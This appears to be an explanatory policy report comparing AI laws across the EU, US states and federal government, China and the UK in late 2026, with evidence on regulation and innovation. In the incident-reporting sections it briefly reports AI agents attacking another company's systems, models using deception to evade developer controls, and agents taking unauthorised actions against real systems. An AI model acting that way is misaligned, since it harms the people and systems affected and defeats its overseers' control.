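In the table below, a "general-purpose model" is one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT. Legislators often measure such models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and the thresholds in the table are 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations. "High-risk" is the EU's label for AI with certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and does not refer to extinction risk.

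The EU and US rows describe the position in early December 2026. The China and UK rows describe it at the start of 2026, so readers should check for later changes. The three state rows cover only the laws on frontier developers.

| Regime | Whom it covers, and the trigger | Main duties | Start date | Enforcer and highest penalty | Foreign firms | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that put such a model on the EU market; extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training content; for the largest models, also risk assessment and incident reports | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes | Yes |
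| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI for hiring, credit, education and other listed purposes, or in regulated products | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, monitoring | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | Mostly national authorities; €15 million or 3% | Yes, also if people in the EU use the output | Yes, but not yet in effect |
| US federal: White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nobody; none | Only if they sign | No |
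| California: Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers that train a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | No exemption for them | Yes |
| New York: RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus a filing with the state and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Yes, but not yet in effect |
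| Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; same as New York | Yes, if they operate a model in the state | Yes, but not yet in effect |
| China: separate rules for each kind of service | Providers of recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, or generative AI for the public | Register algorithms, assess security before launching some services, remove illegal content, label AI output | In stages since March 2022 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; varies, up to ¥50 million or 5% of turnover for grave misuse of personal data | Yes; regulators can have foreign services blocked | Yes |
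| UK: no general AI law | Anyone whose use of AI falls under existing law | Follow data protection, equality, consumer and sector rules | Already in effect | Existing regulators and courts; £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law | Yes, if they serve people in the UK | Existing law binds; safety testing of new models is voluntary |

### The EU's staged dates and separate fines

The AI Act is a single law that starts to apply in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) set out the main dates.

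| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those companies; the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
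| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for hiring, credit scoring, education and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The last three rows come from an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the regulation delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for products, added two bans, and removed nothing already in force. People often describe the regulation as a delay, but that is only partly right.

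Even official summaries can get dates wrong. According to the timeline, the Council and the Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 29 May 2026. But the Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 June, and the official record of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the signing date as 8 July. The error doesn't affect anyone's duties, but a similar mistake about a start date could.

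The EU postponed its deadline to December 2027 partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. The delay matters to companies because those that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension, though legislators could still pass one.

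The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards, although a stricter rule applies to systems for public authorities. The makers of two nearly identical products could therefore have different duties because one product went on sale a month earlier.

The EU AI Act's best-known maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, applies only to the banned practices. For most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small companies, which get the lower. A small company with a turnover of €20 million can therefore be fined at most €600,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, rather than €15 million. Companies that provide general-purpose models also face a maximum of €15 million or 3%, under a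 separate article. The Commission fines them itself, and its power to do so began a year after their duties did.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed what the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised four things:

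- to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems
- to have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- to have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and see that problems get fixed

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Until that happens, no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the Accord, and developers that didn't sign it have made no commitments under it. A signatory that falsely told customers or investors it was keeping its promises might still face a claim for deceiving them.

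The Accord and the Illinois law both use the word "auditor", but they differ a lot in detail. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the companies in the Accord have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, though they will meet to work on standards. Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must also publish the report, with some redactions allowed, within 30 days of receiving it.

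A separate voluntary arrangement lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. It follows an executive order of June 2, 2026, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Another order, issued on the day of the Accord, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, so a search of federal documents for the old term may miss new rules.

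### Signed laws that don't yet apply

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers, and DLA Piper (2026) considers Illinois's audit requirement the one prominent difference. All three laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois can penalise it for breaking its own framework.

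"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the surveys. The text on the New York State Senate website defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

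New York's duty to report AI incidents is narrower than many people would expect. If a model attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, the developer would probably have to report it only under certain conditions. The model must have used deception to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

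Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill had penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million, so descriptions that use the original bill's figures overstate them tenfold.

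Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. It requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, but the framework and the audit become compulsory a year later. California and New York have no equivalent of the audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The statement "Illinois requires audits" is true of the statute, but no developer has to hire an auditor yet.

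The statutes also contain details that summaries leave out or get wrong:

- Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents in New York and Illinois, but the main penalty clauses name only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.
- Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states. New York's act has ten sections, and none is about whistleblowers.
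- Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as taking over AI regulation from its cities. The clause covers only frontier models, so Chicago could probably not copy the outside validation that New York City is considering for such models, but the clause wouldn't stop it from regulating hiring software.

### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and no federal statute overrides the three state laws. Federal politicians have tried several times to limit what states can do, and headlines about these attempts can make it seem that state laws no longer apply.

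In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and notes that none is a statute.

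An executive order directs federal officials, and the task force can sue a state, but a state law stays in force until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI. The suits may not have caused the change, but companies that had prepared for the old law had to start again, so boards need to take such pressure into account.

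The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a plan to turn this limit into a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

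A version of the bill that bans state audit rules could make Illinois's audit unenforceable, whereas a version that sets a federal minimum would leave the audit in place if it counted as stricter. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may still move faster than Congress. A developer should prepare for New York's and Illinois's January deadlines and treat the bill as a sign of what federal law may become.

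### China's separate rules and the UK's existing ones

China has no single AI act. Its regulators have written separate rules for recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), synthetic images and voices (January 2023), generative AI offered to the public (August 2023) and the labelling of AI output (September 2025). To find out what it must do, a company has to list its services and check each one against all four sets of rules. A video app with a personalised feed, face filters and a chatbot could easily fall under all of them.

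China's generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company develops or uses internally without offering it to the public there. New York's law, by contrast, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. China is stricter about launches, requiring a security assessment and algorithm registration for chatbots that could influence public opinion. But much of that assessment concerns political and other illegal content, so it doesn't closely substitute for testing whether people could lose control of the model.

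The UK applies general laws to AI, so it is the easiest country to misread when a table shows an empty cell under "AI law". For example, a London employer that uses AI to reject job applicants is subject to the Equality Act 2010 if the tool discriminates, and to data protection law when it handles their details. The UK does not legally require frontier developers to have their models tested. The government's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

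### Two companies in the same table

Suppose a Canadian company with 90 employees and a turnover of €20 million sells software that ranks job applicants. Its customers are employers in Germany, the UK, China and several US states. A second company, based in California, trains frontier models, earns $20 billion a year and offers a chatbot in all the same places. (Some large American developers don't offer their chatbots in China, but this one wants to.)

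| Regime | Recruitment software | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk rules from 2 December 2027 | Model duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US federal | No special AI law; discrimination law applies | The Accord, if it signed |
| California | Frontier law doesn't apply; state civil rights rules cover automated hiring | Frontier law since January 2026 |
| New York | Frontier law doesn't apply; New York City makes employers have such tools audited for bias | Frontier law from January 2027 |
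| Illinois | Frontier law doesn't apply; since January 2026 the state's Human Rights Act has covered discriminatory AI in hiring | Filing from January 2027, yearly audit from January 2028 |
| China | Data protection law, including limits on fully automated decisions | Security assessment and registration before launching the chatbot |
| UK | Equality and data protection law | Existing law; voluntary safety testing |

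For the recruitment company, the EU will probably be the strictest regime from December 2027. The company will have to manage risks, keep detailed documents and design the software so that people can oversee it. Leaving the final decision to a human won't exempt it, because the Commission's draft guidance focuses on how far the software actually influences the decision, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Software sold before the deadline would be exempt only while its design stays largely the same, which is unlikely for a product that improves every few months.

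Until then, some of the most specific duties concerning the tool come from New York City, where employers must have it audited for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that the tool is being used. They will expect the seller to help. If the software scores applicants' emotions during video interviews, it may already break the EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has applied since February 2025 and carries the higher maximum fine of 7% of turnover.

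None of the three state frontier laws affects the recruitment company, because it doesn't train a model using anywhere near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These laws are central for the developer, and Illinois's will be the most demanding of the three once outsiders have to check the developer's compliance. The EU's high-risk rules hardly concern the developer unless it sells its own product for a purpose such as hiring. But if the recruitment company builds on the developer's model, the developer must supply some of the technical information the recruitment company needs.

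Which regime is strictest for the developer depends on what the board means by strict. The maximum penalty for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which the developer earns in about 26 minutes. The EU's 3% limit would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. China is strictest about launching, because the developer needs a security assessment before it can offer the chatbot. Illinois will be strictest about outside checks.

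A developer can often meet overlapping rules with one procedure. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in all three. A company that reports within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, will meet all three states' deadlines. Crowell & Moring argue that the three states have in effect created a national standard. That fairly describes what large developers will do, but companies in the other 47 states that fall below the thresholds have no such duties.

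### Common errors in comparisons

The most common mistake is to list bills and laws together without distinguishing them. The FRONTIER Act and the New York City Council's package are proposals, so listing them beside California's act makes the United States look more regulated than it is. Listing only laws already in effect would understate regulation by leaving out New York and Illinois a few weeks before their first deadlines. Adding a column for legal status avoids both problems.

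A maximum fine is also a poor guide to what a company will pay. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, and New York and Illinois can't yet have fined anyone under their acts. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1% chance of a €15 million fine in one country and a 50% chance of a €1 million fine in another. Its expected fines are €150,000 and €500,000, so it can expect to pay more in the country with the much lower maximum. To estimate those chances, staff need a list of the regulator's past decisions and a rough count of its inspectors. If there are no past decisions, they should record that instead of treating the maximum as a forecast.

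People also compare one statute with a whole legal system. The New York and Illinois acts give injured people no new right to sue, but they preserve existing rights under other laws, such as negligence law. Discrimination law can also apply to software companies. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue a claim that Workday, which sells recruitment software, had acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. A table that showed only AI statutes would make it look as if Workday had almost no legal exposure in the United States.

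Counting laws is also a poor way to compare regimes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Even the smaller number doesn't measure the burden on a particular company, which may be subject to three of those laws or none.

Comparisons go out of date quickly, so each entry needs the section of the law it comes from and the day someone last checked it. For example, a table that was accurate on December 1, 2026 would have been wrong the next day, when the EU's two new bans began to apply and the extra time for older generative systems to mark their output ended (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026).

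## Judging which regime is better, and for whom

An accurate table of national regimes shows a legislator what each country requires, but not which country she should copy. "Better" could mean that a regime prevents more harm, that it costs less and leaves more room for new products, or that a particular company should build its compliance around it. A regime is rarely best in all three senses. The directors of the Canadian company that sells recruitment software may find the EU's rules the most expensive they face and doubt that the rules protect any job applicant. They may still build the company's compliance around those rules because German employers are its best customers, so their choice isn't evidence that the law works.

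### Whether strict rules slow innovation

Most of the evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Economists usually measure how much something changed in Europe after that date and subtract the change in the United States over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, isolates the law's effect only if Europe and the United States would have changed by the same amount without the law.

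Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, applied it to venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in US companies. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but that drop was not statistically significant. A later version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't. Funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others. The later design is stronger because a shock that hit all European start-ups equally would not affect this comparison.

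Such comparisons can exaggerate the loss if investors move money from one region to the other. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and investors move 10 of them from Europe to the United States. Europe falls to 90 and the United States rises to 110, so the measured loss is 20 deals, although Europe lost only 10 and the world lost none. The data also end 19 months after the law took effect, so they can't show whether investors came back once they understood the law.

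An earlier study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found a fall in European deals overall. DCI's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, a press release about that line of research, reports that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1%. Two of the researchers acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, which appears to be DCI. Their figures may well be right, but a board should look for independent confirmation, as it would with a company's own safety tests.

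Researchers disagree about how much the GDPR reduced the supply of apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps must meet newer technical requirements, and it then purged outdated ones for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps started to fall more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, subject to the same law, lost about 8% of its apps before that date and 10% afterwards.

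Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. But anyone who quotes the one-third figure should mention Google's purge. The law also had benefits that a count of apps leaves out. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, European apps became less intrusive, which was the point of the law.

Some results count as a harm or a benefit depending on the reader. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that after the GDPR took effect, EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to comparable US firms. A critic of the law can call this lost production, while a supporter can reply that the firms now hold less data for thieves to steal.

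The economist Garrett Johnson reviewed this research in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2024) and concluded that most studies found harm to firms and some found real improvements in privacy. He also warned that the law changed what researchers can observe. For example, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a finding that page views and online revenue fell by 12% in data from Adobe, a software company. Some of that drop may come from visitors who refused tracking but used the sites as before.

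The research is fairly good evidence that, in its early years, the GDPR deterred some American investors and raised costs for firms. It is weaker evidence that Europe invented less as a result, and it is an even weaker guide to AI law. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's heaviest duties are for listed uses and a few very large models. Many start-ups will have few duties under the AI Act.

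### What is known about the AI Act so far

The early evidence on the AI Act is mixed, and most of it comes from a period when nobody had to comply with it. After the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the creation of AI start-ups in the EU declined relative to the United States, though the American boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may explain part of that. Research on patents and medical devices found no clear damage. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compared European patent applications before and after three EU policies. AI patents from EU applicants grew by 98%, compared with 79% for US applicants. But the "after" period was a single year, 2021, when the Commission had only just proposed the Act, and the first bans did not apply until February 2025.

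Tomić and Dragičević's result for the GDPR depends on which patents they count. Privacy patents grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. When they counted only patents with applicants from several countries, or inventors from at least three, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. They interpret this as Europe filing fewer trivial patents and more valuable ones, though it could also mean that European inventors work across borders more often.

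They also estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between EU and US research spending as a share of the economy. Industry mix, public funding and fragmented capital markets mattered far more. The estimate is a good reason not to blame regulation for the whole gap, but it is hardly a test of AI law, because their measure of regulation is a general index of rules on product markets.

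Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied medical devices that use AI. They found no sustained, significant change in approvals or patents after the EU announced the Act, although one of their data sources showed a difference between EU and other countries. The Act's duties for such devices don't start until August 2028. Neither study would detect people who decided not to start a company, so both results are compatible with the relative decline in start-ups.

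Newer laws, such as those for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois, have even less of a record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason why the effects of a law can be hard to judge. India's data protection law takes effect just as Indian companies adopt generative AI, so either could be responsible for a change in their output. The book proposes comparing these companies with those in countries that got the technology without the law.

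Catastrophes are too rare for any such comparison to show soon whether a law prevents them. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a major AI accident from 2% to 1%. The probability of ten years without an accident would be 90% with the law and 82% if the law did nothing, so an accident-free decade would be almost no evidence that the law works. Legislators will have to judge these laws by intermediate results, such as whether auditors find faults and whether developers fix them.

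### Whether rules spread and companies move

Supporters of EU regulation often cite the "Brussels effect", in which other countries or foreign companies adopt EU standards. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use the phrase loosely. A foreign company may follow an EU rule because the rule legally applies to it, or because following one practice worldwide is simpler. Both cases differ from a foreign parliament copying the rule into its own law.

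The GDPR is the best example of parliaments copying an EU law. According to Johnson, dozens of countries, including Brazil, China and India, have passed privacy laws since 2016, though some might have done so without the GDPR. Far fewer countries have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found laws modelled on it in Peru and drafts in Canada and Brazil, though drafts often fail. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* had predicted a limited effect early on. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the idea of the Act as a global template with the idea that it is one approach among several and that countries learn from each other.

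Companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbot providers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, while only the French company Mistral mentions the AI Act. But a privacy policy is an odd place to look for compliance with an AI safety law, and the Commission could not yet fine model providers when the study came out.

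The opposite claim, that strict rules drive companies abroad, has some support from finance. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling digital tokens. It tracks how Europe's share of activity changed relative to other regions after US regulators signalled in July 2017 that securities law could apply to tokens. The researchers caution that other events at the time could also explain a shift. Selling tokens from another country is much easier than moving an AI laboratory with its staff and data centres. A frontier developer that leaves California still has to obey EU law if it wants European customers.

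Tomić and Dragičević tested for a brain drain by looking at where AI inventors live and who files their patents. In 2022, EU organisations filed about 98 patents by inventors living in the United States, and US organisations filed about 77 by inventors living in the EU. They conclude that talent flows towards Europe. But their method can't detect the kind of move that worries European politicians most, because a German researcher who moves to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor in these data.

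### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

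Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models of their own.

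The scores therefore don't mean that companies kept half their promises. They also don't show that the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have done the same work without them. The firmer finding is that the public can't tell whether companies kept their promises, because nobody set up a way to check. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises, suited to each company's business, with evidence that outsiders can verify.

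The White House Accord of September 2026 is better in one respect, because it calls for an outside auditor. But the companies' four promises don't include publishing the auditor's findings. A legislator asked to rely on the Accord could reasonably ask the signatories to add that promise.

### The best case for each approach

Binding rules that apply before harm occurs make the most sense when the harm would be irreversible or too large for anyone to compensate. They also keep careless companies from undercutting careful ones, since everyone has to pay for the same tests. Their weakness is that lawmakers must know in advance what to require, and they have little experience to draw on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Among them, only the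 EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Liability after harm avoids that problem, because a court has to judge only what went wrong. Companies know their own products better than a regulator does, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Liability works well if victims can prove who hurt them and the company can pay.

Liability works badly for very large harms. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. A $10 million safeguard that removed the risk would be an excellent investment for society but a poor one for the company. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer were willing to cover the full loss.

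Voluntary standards are quick to write and easy to change, which is an advantage when AI tests go out of date within months and the EU's official technical standards are already late. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different methods and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. But adoption is optional, even for the company that most needs a standard.

Under state direction, a government decides who may train the most powerful models, or builds them itself. The best argument for it is that a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to competitors, whereas a government can slow every developer in the country at once and pay for safety research that no company would profit from. It can also combine restrictions with support, as the EU did when it paired the AI Act with €43 billion for computer chips. The danger is that a government's mistakes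 affect everyone, and that it may use its control for surveillance or join an international AI race.

### How views of existential risk change the ranking

People who see more risk in AI tend to want stronger regulation. Bullock and colleagues analysed a 2023 US survey and found that perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some systems. The table uses reasoning, rather than survey results, to suggest how a consistent person might rank the approaches at three levels of risk.

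| Chance of existential catastrophe this century | Likely first choice | What might change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Liability and existing laws, with voluntary technical standards | Victims who can't prove which company harmed them |
| 1–5% | Compulsory outside tests for the largest models | Evidence that the tests miss dangerous models |
| 20% or more | Power to stop a training run, backed by agreements between countries | Evidence that strict national rules hand the lead to careless developers |

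Two people with the same estimate of AI risk can still disagree about a law. Suppose both put the risk at 6% and agree that a licensing law would cut the part caused by domestic developers by 3 percentage points. One supports the law because she thinks it would add only 1 point by helping less careful foreign developers. The other opposes it because he thinks it would add 4 points. They disagree about what foreign developers would do, so more evidence about how dangerous AI is won't settle the matter.

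Incident reporting is one of the few measures that people with opposite views on AI risk can both support. Sceptics can expect the reports to show that serious failures are rare, while worried people can expect early warning. Neither side has to concede anything about extinction risk, and the reports will help to show who is right.

Evidence from privacy law suggests that a duty to report increases reporting. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (2019) counts 89,271 notifications of data breaches in the GDPR's first year, compared with 945 in the six months before. If both figures cover the same regulators, the yearly rate rose about 47-fold. The paper treats this increase as the clearest sign that the law is effective, but the increase shows only that companies reported more breaches, not that they had fewer.

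The details of a reporting law matter. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's, which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses, and neither has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Near misses are already happening. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Sceptics who want evidence before regulating have as much reason to collect such cases as people who fear the worst.

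Whistleblower protection and better security for model weights can also appeal to both sides. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd may still want to stop a rival country from stealing a model worth billions. The two sides are much less likely to agree on a pause in training or a cap on computing power, because the costs are large and most of the benefit depends on whether the disputed risk is real.

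### Scoring regimes with weights

A committee with several criteria can score each regime on each one, multiply the scores by weights that add up to 1, and add the results. Suppose it scores two regimes from 0 to 10, where a higher cost score means a cheaper regime. One member cares most about safeguards and another about cost.

| Criterion | Regime A | Regime B | First member's weights | Second member's weights |
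|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Legal certainty | 7 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Low cost | 3 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | | A 6.3, B 5.2 | A 4.8, B 6.4 |

For the first member, A's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.3. The members reach opposite conclusions even though they agree on every fact about the two regimes. If legal certainty keeps its weight of 0.2, the regimes tie when safeguards have a weight of about 0.38 and low cost about 0.42. The committee can therefore ask each member whether safeguards deserve a weight above or below 0.38, instead of debating exact weights.

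The scores are as open to doubt as the weights. With the first member's weights, A's lead disappears if its safeguards should have scored 5.8 instead of 8. An error of that size is quite possible, because people know so little about what AI laws achieve. The committee should set its weights before it sees the totals, so that members can't choose weights that produce the winner they already wanted.

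Adding up scores also lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. With the second member's weights, a regime with no safeguards could win if it were cheap enough. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely should set a minimum score, such as 6 for safeguards, and compare only the regimes that reach it. That minimum would exclude Regime B regardless of its cost.

A published country ranking is usually the same calculation with somebody else's criteria, scores and weights. A ranking of "AI readiness" may reward computing power and skilled workers, which help business but don't protect anyone. A ranking that gives points for having rules can also mislead. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 16 had provisions in at least three of four areas of governance, but only 22% of all the provisions were legally binding. Counting only binding duties,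 rather than all provisions, could change the order of the countries considerably.

Even the choice of countries can change the result if the publisher rescales each criterion so that the best country gets 10 and the worst gets 0. Suppose regimes A and B are compared with weights of 0.3 for safeguards, 0.25 for legal certainty and 0.45 for low cost, and A leads by 5.5 to 4.5 after rescaling. Regime C is then added, scoring 0 for safeguards, 0 for legal certainty and 5 for low cost. B is no longer the worst on safeguards or certainty, so its total rises to 7.4 while A's stays at 5.5, although neither country has changed its laws. A reader should therefore check how the scores were calculated before looking at which country won, and be wary when a country moves several places in a year without passing any new law.

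### One standard everywhere or one for each country

A company that operates in several countries can apply the strictest standard everywhere or adapt its product to each market. Which is cheaper depends largely on whether the legal differences affect the product itself or only its documentation. Suppose the recruitment company would spend €300,000 a year to meet EU rules for its European customers, or €380,000 to apply them to all its customers. If a separate, lighter version for other countries costs €150,000 a year to build and test, adapting costs €450,000 in total, so the single standard is cheaper. If only the paperwork differs and the second version costs €40,000 a year, adapting costs €340,000 and is cheaper than the single standard.

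Experts disagree about which case is typical for AI. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that the GDPR made companies rebuild their data systems, so keeping a weaker system for other countries would have saved them nothing. With AI, by contrast, a company can use the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documents. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide. Both can be right, since Christoph's argument fits the recruitment company better and Iradukunda's fits the frontier developer, which won't want to train a separate model for each market.

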